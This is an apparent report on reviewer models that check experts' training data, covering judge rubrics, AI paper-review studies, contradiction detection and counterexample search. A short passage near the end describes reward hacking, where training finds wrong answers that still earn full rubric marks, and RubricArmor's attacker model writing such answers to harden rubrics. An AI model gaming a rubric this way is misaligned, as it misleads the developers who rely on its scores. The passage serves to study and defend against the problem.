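- A pre-annotation assistant suggests labels before a contractor opens the task.
- A real-time assistant drafts text when the contractor asks for it.
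- A judge grades the contractor's finished work against a rubric and explains each grade.

Only the judge is a reviewer model. The two assistants offer suggestions before the contractor has settled on an answer, so the risk of over-reliance is greater.

The judge can use two kinds of rubric. The first kind takes off points for errors:

S = M − Σ eᵢmᵢ

Here S is the score, M is the maximum score, eᵢ is the penalty for one error of type i, and mᵢ is the number of errors of that type. If the maximum is 100 and the penalty for each factual error is 10 points, an answer with two factual errors scores 80.

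The second kind grades the work on several criteria and adds up the results, giving more weight to the criteria that matter most:

S = Σ wᵢ × (grade on criterion i ÷ number of possible grades)

Wang and colleagues give an example with weights of 30% for helpfulness, 30% for truthfulness and 40% for harmlessness. An answer with grades of 3, 2 and 5 out of 5 scores

0.30 × 3/5 + 0.30 × 2/5 + 0.40 × 5/5 = 70%

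With this formula, strong grades can make up for a weak one. An answer with the lowest grade for truthfulness and top grades for everything else would score 76%, more than the answer in the example. A developer who wants one serious fault to guarantee a low score needs a separate cap, like the one for drug doses.

Researchers set a pass mark for each project. Work that reaches it gets the status "PASSED", and work below it gets "REDO". The system sends "REDO" work back to its author with the feedback and keeps it out of the training data.

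Meta tested each role in a separate study. In the first, 46 contractors in two equal groups labelled comments on social media posts by answering eight yes-or-no questions about each comment. One group worked alone, and the other saw a model's suggestions, with the likelier labels already ticked. Both groups did the same 1,187 tasks. The suggestions saved about 3 seconds per task, or 12%, and accuracy hardly changed (96.3% without them and 96.5% with them). The results varied between questions, and contractors' precision in marking comments as informative fell from 62.5% to 40.0% with the model's help. Few comments were informative, so a small number of labels could explain the drop.

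The researchers also wanted to measure over-reliance. Contractors took longer on tasks where their answers differed from the model's (the correlation between time and agreement was −0.37), and the researchers concluded that professional contractors evaluate suggestions critically. But changing a ticked label itself takes time, and a contractor who accepted a wrong suggestion would count as agreeing with the model. The share of wrong suggestions that contractors left in place would be a more direct measure.

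The second study gives clearer evidence of over-reliance. Two groups of 10 contractors answered questions about 714 images, and one group could read a model's draft first. Meta had told that group to write their own answers and not to paste in the draft. Auditors compared the answers without knowing which group had written them. Overall, they found the assisted answers slightly more helpful and about equally accurate. On questions about what was going on in a scene, however, they judged the unassisted answer more accurate 46.7% of the time and the assisted one 13.3%. There were just 40 of these questions, but Wang and colleagues traced the difference to made-up details that contractors had carried from the drafts into their own answers. Assisted answers were 39% longer and took 23% more time, though contractors reported that the drafts made writing less tiring.

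In the third study, the judge, Llama 3 70B, graded answers to such image questions as "Good", "Minimum" or "Insufficient" on four criteria: comprehensiveness, grammar and presentation, following instructions, and tone. Seventeen Meta researchers checked its work on 397 answers and agreed with all four grades for 79.6% of the answers. Agreement on single criteria ranged from 83% for comprehensiveness to 92% for both grammar and following instructions.

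These figures look better than they are, because the researchers chose "Good" about 90% of the time on average, and a judge that graded everything "Good" would have matched them about as often. They also saw the judge's grades before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. Many of them complained that the judge was too harsh, even though it gave fewer low grades than they did. The "REDO" rule depends on the judge picking out weak answers, and the study doesn't show how well it does that.

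### Checking a rubric before anyone uses it

A judge's performance also depends on the wording of its rubric. Wang and colleagues report that better definitions of criteria and error types raised their judge's precision by 11% and its recall by 6%. It therefore makes sense to review a rubric before using it.

*OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at UT Southwestern Medical Center that grades recordings and written work, mostly from medical training. SimRubrics checks whether each of the platform's grading criteria is clear and measurable. For example, "communicates effectively" is too vague because two graders could watch the same conversation and reasonably give different scores. A clearer criterion would name something a grader can observe, such as whether the student asked the patient to repeat the instructions back.

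For important rubrics, SimRubrics uses Gemini, Claude and Grok, three models from different companies. Each model analyses the criterion on its own, then criticises the other two analyses. SimRubrics combines the results into one recommendation that covers what to change, why, and the trade-offs. The rubric's author can accept the recommendation, edit it, or give an instruction that starts another round. The software saves every accepted version, and the author can try the current one on a sample recording. Shakur and colleagues support the platform's design with experience from more than 7,000 graded recordings and documents, but that experience does not measure how often SimRubrics' recommendations are right.

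This process takes one criterion at a time, so finding a conflict between two criteria requires another check. A reviewer model can take each pair of criteria and look for an answer that would satisfy both. If a rubric requires "no more than 100 words" and also "every exception to the rule, with an example", the model may find that no answer to a particular prompt can meet both requirements. A rubric with 30 criteria has 435 pairs, so a model can check them all.

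If an expert writes two criteria that are exact opposites, every answer satisfies one and fails the other. When the criteria have equal weight, all answers get the same number of points from the pair, so the pair doesn't affect which answers the trained model learns to give. When the weights differ, answers that satisfy the heavier criterion score higher, and the model learns to ignore the lighter one.

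Some developers leave such conflicts in on purpose. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model write a rubric from the points of view of a user, an expert in the field, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. The model writes a few criteria for each role, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The system then removes a criterion only if its wording exactly matches an earlier one, so similar and conflicting criteria stay in the rubric.

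They give two reasons for leaving conflicting criteria in the rubric. A model that merged or reconciled criteria would be making another judgement, and its biases could end up in the rubric. Also, when criteria from several roles are similar, the repetition may mean the point is important. Using their rubrics identified the best of several answers more often than using rubrics written from a single point of view. With the largest model they tried, accuracy on the RewardBench-2 test rose from 64.4% to 74.5%. This comparison shows the benefit of using several roles, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving conflicts in.

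In one of their examples, a user asks for an analysis of every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The rubric written from one point of view rewards listing all the companies, while the rubric written from five points of view rewards admitting that this is impractical and narrowing the scope. If both criteria appeared in one rubric, a program that deleted one of them would determine what counts as a good answer. When a human expert has written the rubric, a reviewer model can ask her which she meant.

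### How accurate are flags on expert-level text?

The best evidence comes from scientific papers, where reviewers have long criticised experts' writing in detail. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' reviewers and some from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read the papers' supplementary files and code and search the web, but not the publishers' sites, which might have contained the published paper or its reviews.

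The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If they rated it above 0, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, had the highest significance and came with enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
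|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones tended to matter more. GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the best human. The other two models' leads were small enough to be due to chance. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues consider this a stricter test for the models, but the limit may also have helped the models, because a reviewer who can make only five points will probably leave out the trivial ones.

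For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9% of the time. Because most criticisms were judged correct, they would often have agreed on correctness by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that adjusts for this, was 0.28 for correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Another measure, better suited to such lopsided data, was 0.82. Even so, when one scientist rejected a criticism, a colleague would often have accepted it.

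The scientists' most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the models lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing, but replied that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. In another 37 comments, the complaint was that a model had reported something missing that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper contained an equation for this purpose. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the amount of material, because a model that runs out of room for everything it has read summarises the earlier parts and loses details.

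Fifteen comments praised the models for noticing that one part of a paper contradicted another. In a paper on simulating electrons, GPT-5.2 found that a formula in the text did not match the algorithm, and used the source code to show why the difference mattered. None of the other reviewers had checked this. The scientist was impressed and admitted to rarely reading the code because it takes too long. These comments suggest that a model is more reliable when it can quote two conflicting passages than when it claims that something is absent, since it can only be sure of an absence if it has read and remembered everything.

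Kim and colleagues also built an automatic version of the test, in which an AI model is the judge. GPT-5.4's precision was 93.8% when only fully positive criticisms counted as correct, but it made only 26.6% of the fully positive criticisms that human reviewers had made. With a limit of fifteen criticisms instead of five, that share rose to 42.3% and precision stayed at about 95%. This measure of recall doesn't count valid points that the human reviewers missed.

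### Tests with known contradictions

*PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) covers only contradictions, whereas the *Nature* study covers criticism of every kind. The researchers used a language model to search about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for remarks about possible inconsistencies. People then checked these remarks against the papers and confirmed 384 contradictions in 353 papers, such as a figure that defines a quantity differently from the text. The researchers used only rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors had not replied to the reviews, because other authors had usually fixed the problem.

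Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. One task is to identify the contradiction, another is to choose the right way to fix it, and a third is to match two figures or tables that conflict. The 21 models averaged between 27.8% and 53.9%. GPT-5 did best, but its score depended on how much of the paper it had to read:

| GPT-5's task | Only the conflicting parts | Full pages | Whole paper |
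|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the contradiction | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% |
| Choose the right fix | 54.4% | 51.0% | 41.1% |

Developers have released much stronger models since, so these scores are out of date, but the pattern is still useful for designing a review system. If a search step can bring the two relevant passages together, the reviewer model can detect a contradiction more easily than if it has to find them in a long document.

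In the first version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right answer 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, just from the wording of the options. Rewriting the options in a uniform, structured format cut this to 34.0%. Eight experienced researchers scored 27.5% without the paper, 77.5% with the relevant parts and 65.0% with the whole paper. They answered only ten questions each, all in the original wording, so their scores are a rough guide to human performance. The test can't measure how often a model raises a false alarm, because every question is about a passage with a real contradiction.

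Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in finding contradictions between experts. In *When Reviews Disagree*, they collected 800 pairs of reviews, with both reviews in each pair covering the same machine-learning paper. Human annotators found a contradiction in 352 pairs and none in the other 448. GPT-5.2, prompted once to find contradictions, missed 29% of the pairs that had one and raised a false alarm on 30% of the pairs that didn't.

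Their own system, IMPACT, reduced these figures to 19% and 16%. It first looks for conflicting remarks about one aspect at a time, such as clarity or originality. In a separate test, this step alone cut missed contradictions from 30% to 11% but increased false alarms from 37% to 51%. The later steps remove many of the false alarms. Two models independently rate how serious each conflict is, from 0 (no conflict) to 3. If they disagree, they debate for several rounds but can't change their ratings, which stops one from simply adopting the other's rating. A third model then picks one of the two ratings, and the system discards any conflict rated 0.

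IMPACT's error rates imply that about 80% of the pairs it flagged in this collection contained a contradiction. As with Critique-RL's verdicts, the share would be much lower where problems are rare, falling to about 21% if only 5% of pairs contained a contradiction. It might be somewhat higher than that in practice, because a language model had already picked out the 800 pairs as likely contradictions, so the 448 without one were probably harder to judge than average. The remaining mistakes came mainly from vague or relative wording and from sentences that discuss several aspects at once.

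### What carries over from papers to training data

Training data is easier to review than a paper in some ways. An answer, a score and a rubric may fit on two pages, so the reviewer model is less likely to lose track of the text. The developer can also include some of a field's norms in the guidelines. If particle physicists don't expect authors to publish certain details, one line in the rubric can prevent the objection that GPT-5.2 raised. But checking an expert's judgement against hundreds of earlier ones is difficult in the same way as reviewing a long document.

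The biggest difference between papers and training data is how often there is something to criticise. Almost any paper could be better in some respect, and in the *Nature* study each model made at least two criticisms of every paper it reviewed. But many ratings and model answers are right, and a reviewer model that always found two problems would waste the expert's time on all of these, so it must be able to report nothing. Accuracy is therefore likely to be lower on training data with few errors than it was on papers.

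Researchers expect reviews of their papers and have months to respond, while an expert writing training data may have an hour for the whole task. In a 2025 trial at ICLR, an AI system commented on the reviewers' own writing, which is closer to the expert's situation.

### Disagreements worth keeping

Some contradictions between experts reflect real differences of opinion. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees separately review about 10% of its submissions. Kim and colleagues note that both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. In their own study, only about a quarter of a human reviewer's criticisms matched any in another's review of the same paper. Most of this variation came from reviewers noticing different things, which is a good reason to have more than one reviewer.

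Suppose one physician recommends surgery for a back injury and another recommends physiotherapy. They may have different patients in mind, and both can be right once each states the conditions. They may agree on the facts but weigh the risks differently. Or the medical evidence may be unsettled. The reviewer model should not push them towards a single answer in any of these cases. It can ask each for reasons, and the developer can store both judgements along with the conditions. Training only on cases where experts agree would leave out many of the hardest questions, and the trained model might learn to sound certain about questions that are unsettled in the field.

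The reviewer model still has to separate these cases from mistakes. A severity grade like IMPACT's can help the developer decide which conflicts to look at first, but conflicts of any severity can be legitimate or mistaken. The experts' reasons are more informative. If one physician has misread the patient's age, for example, a conversation will usually reveal this quickly. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their system to monitor or penalise reviewers, and the same applies to experts who train models. If a developer cut experts' pay each time they contradicted a colleague, the experts would have a reason to guess what the colleague would write.

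### Why consistency is not correctness

An expert can also be consistent and wrong. If the pharmacist believed that a dangerous dose was safe, she might give high scores to every answer that recommended it, and her explanations would match her scores. A reviewer model that only compared her judgements with one another would miss the error.

Comparing an expert's answers to equivalent questions catches lapses of attention much better than it catches misconceptions. Suppose an expert answers two equivalent yes-or-no questions and has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent lapses, the two answers conflict 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and both are wrong, and so undetected, only 1% of the time. If the errors all come from one false belief, both answers are wrong 10% of the time and they never conflict.

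Resolving a contradiction can make the data worse. An expert who has judged one case correctly and a similar case wrongly may change the correct judgement when the contradiction is flagged. The judgements then look consistent, but the model trains on two bad examples instead of one. A reviewer model can reduce this risk by showing both cases without suggesting which one to change, and by asking the expert to write down the principle that should decide them. It can then test the principle against an outside source or look for a case where it fails.

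## Generating counterexamples to an expert's claim

Experts often make general claims: that a treatment suits every patient with certain symptoms, that a rule covers every contract of some type, or that a program works for every input. Such a claim has the form

for every x, if H(x) then P(x)

where H(x) means that the case x meets the claim's conditions, and P(x) means that the conclusion holds for it. A counterexample is a case for which H is true and P is false. Take the claim that every continuous function (one whose graph has no breaks) is differentiable (has a definite slope at every point). The function |x| is a counterexample because its graph is a V, which has no breaks but also no definite slope at the tip. One counterexample refutes a claim, however many examples support it.

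A counterexample is often easier to check than a general criticism. If an expert reads in a model's review that her method "may be unreliable in unusual cases", she has to work out which cases those are and whether the method really fails on them. With a counterexample, she only has to check whether one specific case meets the claim's conditions and whether the conclusion is false for it. Checking the case can take seconds, even if finding it took a long search. She also doesn't need to trust the model, because a valid counterexample refutes the claim regardless of its source. The advantage shrinks when the conclusion is hard to test, for example when only a clinical trial could show that a treatment harms some group of patients.

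### A worked example: making change

Suppose a user asks the trained model for a program that pays any amount with as few coins as possible. The program must work for any set of coin values the user chooses, as long as the set includes 1. The model's program takes the largest coin that fits, subtracts it, and repeats until nothing is left. A programming expert approves it and comments that taking the largest coin always gives the fewest coins. She may be thinking of American coins, for which this is true.

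In her claim, x is a set of coins together with an amount. H(x) says that the set includes a 1, and P(x) says that the program uses the fewest coins possible. The reviewer model looks for sets in which the largest coin leaves an awkward remainder, and tries coins of 1, 3 and 4:

| Amount | Program's coins | Fewest coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
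| 5 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| 6 | 4, 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The coin set includes a 1, so the case meets the claim's conditions. The program uses three coins for the amount 6, but two 3s are enough, so the claim's conclusion is false. The expert can check both points without knowing how the reviewer model found the case.

She can now lower her rating and correct the program. A correct version considers every coin as the possible first choice. If f(a) is the fewest coins that make the amount a, then f(0) = 0 and

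f(a) = 1 + the smallest value of f(a − c) over all coins c that fit

For the amount 6, the first coin can be 1, 3 or 4, which leaves 5, 3 or 2. These need two, one and two more coins, so f(6) = 1 + 1 = 2.

If the user had asked only about American coins, the expert could keep the program and narrow her comment. Adding a special rule that pays 6 as 3 and 3 would be a poor repair, because the program would still pay 10 with four coins (4, 4, 1, 1) when three are enough (4, 3, 3). The reviewer model therefore has to search for counterexamples again after every change.

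### Propose, search, check, revise

The same loop works for other claims:

1. Propose: the expert or the trained model makes a claim.
2. Search: the reviewer model looks for a case that might refute it.
3. Check: a program, another model or the expert tests whether the case meets the conditions and whether the conclusion is false.
4. Revise: the author changes the claim or the work behind it, and the search begins again.

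The loop comes from program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to match a specification. In 2006, Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues described a method now known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A programmer leaves gaps in a program and specifies what the finished program should do. The synthesiser fills the gaps so that the program works on a few sample inputs, and a checker looks for an input on which it fails. Each failing input joins the samples, and the synthesiser tries again. Keeping the old counterexamples prevents a later version from bringing back an earlier fault. An expert can do the same by keeping the coins 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6 as a permanent test.

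Several recent systems use language models for the search and ordinary software for the check. *Solvita* (2026) describes a team of models that write programs for competition problems, including a component called the Hacker that tries to break them. The system measures the Hacker's work with two rates:

valid-input rate = inputs that obey the problem's rules ÷ all inputs proposed

break rate = valid inputs that make the program fail ÷ valid inputs

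If the Hacker proposes 20 inputs, 16 of them obey the rules, and 4 of those 16 make the program fail, the valid-input rate is 80% and the break rate is 25%. A counterexample must meet H and make P false. The valid-input rate measures how often the inputs meet H, and the break rate measures how often the valid ones make P false. *CodeHacker* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of a model's attacks that make a submitted program fail.

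This kind of check can also filter a reviewer model's objections. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), models judged whether a rewritten program still did the same thing as the original. A model that reported a change in behaviour had to supply a test. Software ran the test on both versions, and the answer counted as correct only if the test showed the difference. All 226 rewrites were faulty, so the study doesn't show how often models object to a correct one.

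### REFUTE: solving a problem versus refuting a wrong solution

REFUTE, a benchmark from 2025, measures how well models find counterexamples to wrong programs. Each task gives the model a programming-competition problem, the rules for valid inputs and a program that gives a wrong answer on at least one of them. For example, a program might pack a knapsack by always choosing the item with the most value per kilogram, which doesn't always give the highest total value. The model must find an input that exposes the fault, and it may write code to generate one. Software checks that the input obeys the rules, then compares the wrong program's output with that of a correct program.

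Models that could solve an estimated 48% of the problems found counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the wrong solutions, according to *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026). The gap is surprising, but a model can often solve a problem with a standard method it has seen many times. To refute a particular program, it has to work out what that program does, notice where it departs from a correct one, and build an input that triggers the fault.

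Because of this gap, a reviewer model's skill in a subject is weak evidence that it can refute mistakes in that subject. Developers have to test its ability to refute mistakes separately, and may have to train for it.

### Training models to disprove: *Learning to Disprove*

Training needs a large supply of false claims, and textbooks contain few. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, made them by removing conditions from true theorems. Suppose that a theorem has two conditions:

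for every x, if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x)

Dropping H₁ leaves a stronger claim, that H₂(x) alone implies C(x). If the theorem needed H₁, this claim is false, and a counterexample is an x for which H₂ is true and C is false. For instance, every even number greater than 2 is composite (a product of two smaller whole numbers). Without "greater than 2", the claim is false, and 2 is a counterexample.

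The researchers applied this method to about 322,000 theorems and obtained about 575,000 problems. Some have no solution, because a theorem may hold without the dropped condition. The software filtered out conditions that the theorem's existing proof didn't use, but another proof might not require a condition that the existing one used.

Two models then work on each problem. The first proposes a counterexample in ordinary language. The second writes a proof in Lean that the counterexample works. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose software checks every step of a proof. The researchers keep the successful attempts, train both models on them and repeat the process.

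At first the models fail on most hard problems and learn nothing from them. Li and colleagues therefore added a partial reward. Any counterexample has to violate the dropped condition H₁, because otherwise the original theorem would apply and C would be true. The reward is

0.8 × (Lean accepts the proof that H₂ is true and C is false) + 0.2 × (Lean accepts the proof that H₁ is false)

where each bracket is worth 1 or 0. With the number 2 above, the second part rewards a proof that 2 is not greater than 2. On problems set aside for validation, training with both parts raised the share that the models solved on the first try from about 43% to about 49%.

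Li and colleagues tested the trained models on three tasks. One used 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples. Another used about 3,000 reasoning steps that an AI system had proposed while proving theorems, where a counterexample shows that a step is wrong. The third used about 3,000 translations of theorems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. If the original theorem is true but its translation has a counterexample, the translation contains a mistake. The table gives the number of problems solved:

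| Task | DeepSeek-R1, one try | Best other model, one try | Trained models, one try | Trained models, nine tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook counterexamples | 61 | 127 | 222 | 302 |
| Reasoning steps | 51 | 144 | 213 | 295 |
| Translations into Lean | 27 | 111 | 174 | 313 |

The task of refuting reasoning steps is closest to reviewing an expert's explanation. The trained models refuted only 7% of these steps on the first try, but many steps may have been correct, so the highest possible score is unknown.

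These scores combine two skills, finding a counterexample and proving in Lean that it works. Replacing only the untrained proposer with the trained one raised the share of textbook problems solved on the first try from 14.1% to 15.2%. Replacing only the proof writer raised it to 19.1%, and replacing both raised it to 20.9%. Most of the improvement came from writing better proofs, so an expert who can check a counterexample by hand would gain less than the table suggests.

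Even proof software can't check whether it was given the right problem. An earlier draft of the paper included a theorem about a sequence of numbers, with the conclusion that the 14th term is not 523. A counterexample needs a 14th term of 523, but the draft specified a 14th term other than 523. A model supplied a sequence whose 14th term was 0, which met the request but agreed with the theorem's conclusion, so it wasn't a counterexample. A reader, Terry Ding, pointed out the error in the formulation. The corrected paper keeps the old outputs as examples of mistakes, with a warning that they don't show how well the models do on the corrected problem. A developer who translates an expert's claim into a form that software can check should therefore ask the expert to confirm the translation.

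### Newer results, and whether the gap has closed

In October 2026, Zouak and colleagues released SymCE, a collection of 4,707 false claims in university algebra and analysis, made by removing conditions from true theorems. Models write each counterexample as one line of Python instead of a formal proof, and a small program tests whether it meets the remaining conditions and makes the conclusion false. A language model wrote these checking programs, so one author reviewed 177 of their decisions by hand and agreed with 97.7%.

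Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families found counterexamples to between 42% and 58% of the 201 test claims on the first try. With eight tries, the best score was 77%. The prompts specified the form a counterexample should take, such as a pair of numbers, which made the task easier.

SymCE also exposed a danger in training. Zouak and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on examples of counterexamples. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using two different rewards. They also asked each version of the model whether 347 true theorems were true:

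| Version of the model | Found a counterexample to a false claim | Recognised a true theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% |
| Fine-tuned on counterexamples | 35% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with partial credit | 50% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning without partial credit | 50% | 65% |

Every claim in the fine-tuning data was false, so the model learned to respond to any claim with something that looked like a counterexample, and it did this even for true theorems. A reviewer model that did the same would be useless on experts' work, because most of that work is right.

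Reinforcement learning undid much of the damage, but the result depended on the reward. With partial credit, a case that met every condition of the claim earned 0.35 points even when the conclusion was true, although such a case refutes nothing. The model also lost points for answering that no counterexample existed. The reward without partial credit gave a point only when the conclusion was false. Models trained with the two rewards found equally many counterexamples, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the difference. Li and colleagues also use a partial reward, but they don't report how often their models invent counterexamples to true claims.

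Stronger models have begun to refute claims that experts believed. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 200 conjectures (statements that mathematicians have proposed but not proved) from recent papers. They gave each one to GPT-5.6 Sol and, if it reached no answer, tried GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. A typical attempt cost less than $2.

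Fresh copies of the same models accepted 84% of these results, but no specialists checked them. An AI rated about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two models as standard examples that a specialist would think to try. If that is right, many authors had either published a conjecture without trying the obvious cases or left out a condition they took for granted. A reviewer model would be useful to authors who hadn't tried the obvious cases, but might just annoy those who had left out a condition.

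Neither study directly shows that the gap has closed, because neither repeats REFUTE's comparison between solving problems and refuting wrong solutions. REFUTE's scores come from early-2025 models and probably understate what current models can do. But on SymCE, even the best commercial model missed 42% of false claims on its first try, although strong models usually handle mathematics at that level well.

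### Finding bad answers that satisfy a rubric

Most of experts' work has no program to check it. But a rubric implies that any answer meeting every criterion is good, and a reviewer model can try to refute that general claim. Here x is an answer, H(x) means that x meets every criterion, and P(x) means that x is good. A counterexample is a bad answer that meets every criterion.

Wrong answers that satisfy a rubric matter because reinforcement learning tends to find them, just as it finds answers that exploit a reward model. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer can add that Paris is in Asia and still get full marks.

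RubricArmor, a system that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Rubric Armor*, looks for such answers before training starts. A model writes a first rubric, and the system then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy the rubric but contains a serious fault, and names the fault.
2. A grading model scores the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
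3. A separate judge confirms that the fault is present and makes the answer substantially worse.
4. A repair model changes the rubric.
5. The grading model scores the bad answer again. The system accepts the new rubric only if the score falls and another model confirms that the change addresses the fault and leaves other valid criteria intact.

The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row bring no accepted change. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The original rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, counting a tie as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, while the best competing method reached 74.0%. Rubrics barely grew, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one set of tests, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

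The researchers also tried two weaker versions of the attack. When the attacker only described possible faults in the rubric, accuracy was 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat questions, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, probably because the repairs addressed faults that weren't real and penalised good answers. When the attacker wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate fault, accuracy was 72.8%. These results suggest that a concrete counterexample works better than a general criticism, but both weaker versions also skipped the judge's confirmation, which may explain part of the difference.

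Better rubrics also led to better models. The researchers trained three small models on rubrics from several methods and compared them on five measures. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. However, GPT-4.1 judged the answers, so the comparisons don't show what human experts would prefer.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, compare model-written rubrics with experts' own. They work at Handshake AI, part of a company that recruits experts to train models. Their system drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then fills gaps in several ways, including two kinds of probe:

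- In negative probing, a model writes an answer that it knows to be bad but that the rubric may overlook.
- In completeness probing, a model tries to write an excellent answer that meets every criterion.

In both probes, a reviewer model reads the answer without seeing the rubric. It lists faults in negative probing and missing information in completeness probing. Another model turns the relevant points into new criteria. Hiding the rubric makes sense because a reviewer who has just read the criteria may look only for what they cover.

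The system also removes criteria, since having more doesn't always make a rubric better. It drops a criterion if the weak model's answers pass it clearly more often than the strong model's, or if an evasive answer could satisfy it.

To measure quality, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers to each task, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert's. They then calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated:

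| After this step | Average number of criteria | Average correlation with experts' rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Adding criteria from other drafts and from the prompt | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Removing misleading criteria | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Negative probing helped more than any other step, while adding criteria from other drafts and from the prompt did not help on average. A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. In an experiment on health questions, a model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 4.5% higher on doctors' criteria than one trained with the competing method's rubrics.

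A correlation of 0.428 is still far from agreement, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics. Both papers test repairs to model-written rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues say their method could also start from a human-written rubric, but they didn't test this. The reviewer model could then show the expert a bad answer that gets full marks under her rubric and ask what is wrong with it. Her reply would supply the missing criterion. She would also replace the AI judge, whose mistakes can end up in the rubric, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

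A rubric can also be too strict. Under the attorney's original line about oral agreements, a good answer that mentioned the exception would have lost points. The claim being tested here is that every good answer meets the criteria, so a counterexample is a good answer that fails one. Neither system deliberately searches for such answers. If a developer searches only for bad answers, the rubric could grow stricter each round and penalise more good ones.

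### Edge cases for definitions and value judgements

Experts also write definitions, and a borderline case can show that a definition doesn't match what they mean. A definition can be too broad, too narrow or both. Take the rubric that limited the score of any answer with an unsupported drug dose. Suppose that its author now defines a dose as supported "if the answer cites a source for it". The reviewer model could ask about two cases:

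- The answer cites an anonymous blog post. The dose meets the definition, but the author may not want to count it as supported.
- The user pastes in the leaflet from the packet, and the answer repeats its dose without a citation. The dose fails the definition, but the author may want to count it.

The expert might change the definition to "the answer cites a reliable medical source, or the dose appears in a document that the user supplied". The reviewer model could then generate a counterexample in which the user supplies a leaflet for tablets of a different strength.

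Cases that differ in only one respect are especially informative. If a rubric requires a "recent" source, the model can vary only the source's date. If the rubric's author would set the limit somewhere between 0 and 32 years, asking first about a 16-year-old source halves the range, and five such questions narrow it to a single year. This method assumes that the author has one limit in mind. She may accept an older source on anatomy than on cancer drugs, and that distinction would be worth adding to the rubric.

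Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues studied this approach in 2023, calling it generative active task elicitation. A language model interviewed people about their preferences, such as when they thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, by either asking questions or inventing cases for them to judge. The interviews often captured people's preferences better than their own written instructions did, and raised considerations they had not thought of. However, the participants were only describing their preferences, and an expert who trains a model also has to get the facts of her field right.

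For value judgements, a surprising case doesn't settle whether the rule is wrong. Suppose a physician writes that a good answer always gives a patient's full prognosis when the patient asks for it. The reviewer model describes a woman who has just read a frightening scan result. She is alone and panicking, and she asks how long she has to live. These three statements can't all be true:

1. A good answer always gives the full prognosis when the patient asks for it.
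2. This patient has asked for it.
3. A good answer to this patient would not give the full prognosis straight away.

To be consistent, the physician must give up one of the three statements, but it doesn't have to be any particular one. She may give up the first by adding an exception for patients in acute distress. She may instead give up the second because she reads the message as a plea for comfort, or the third because she believes patients have a right to the truth even when it hurts.

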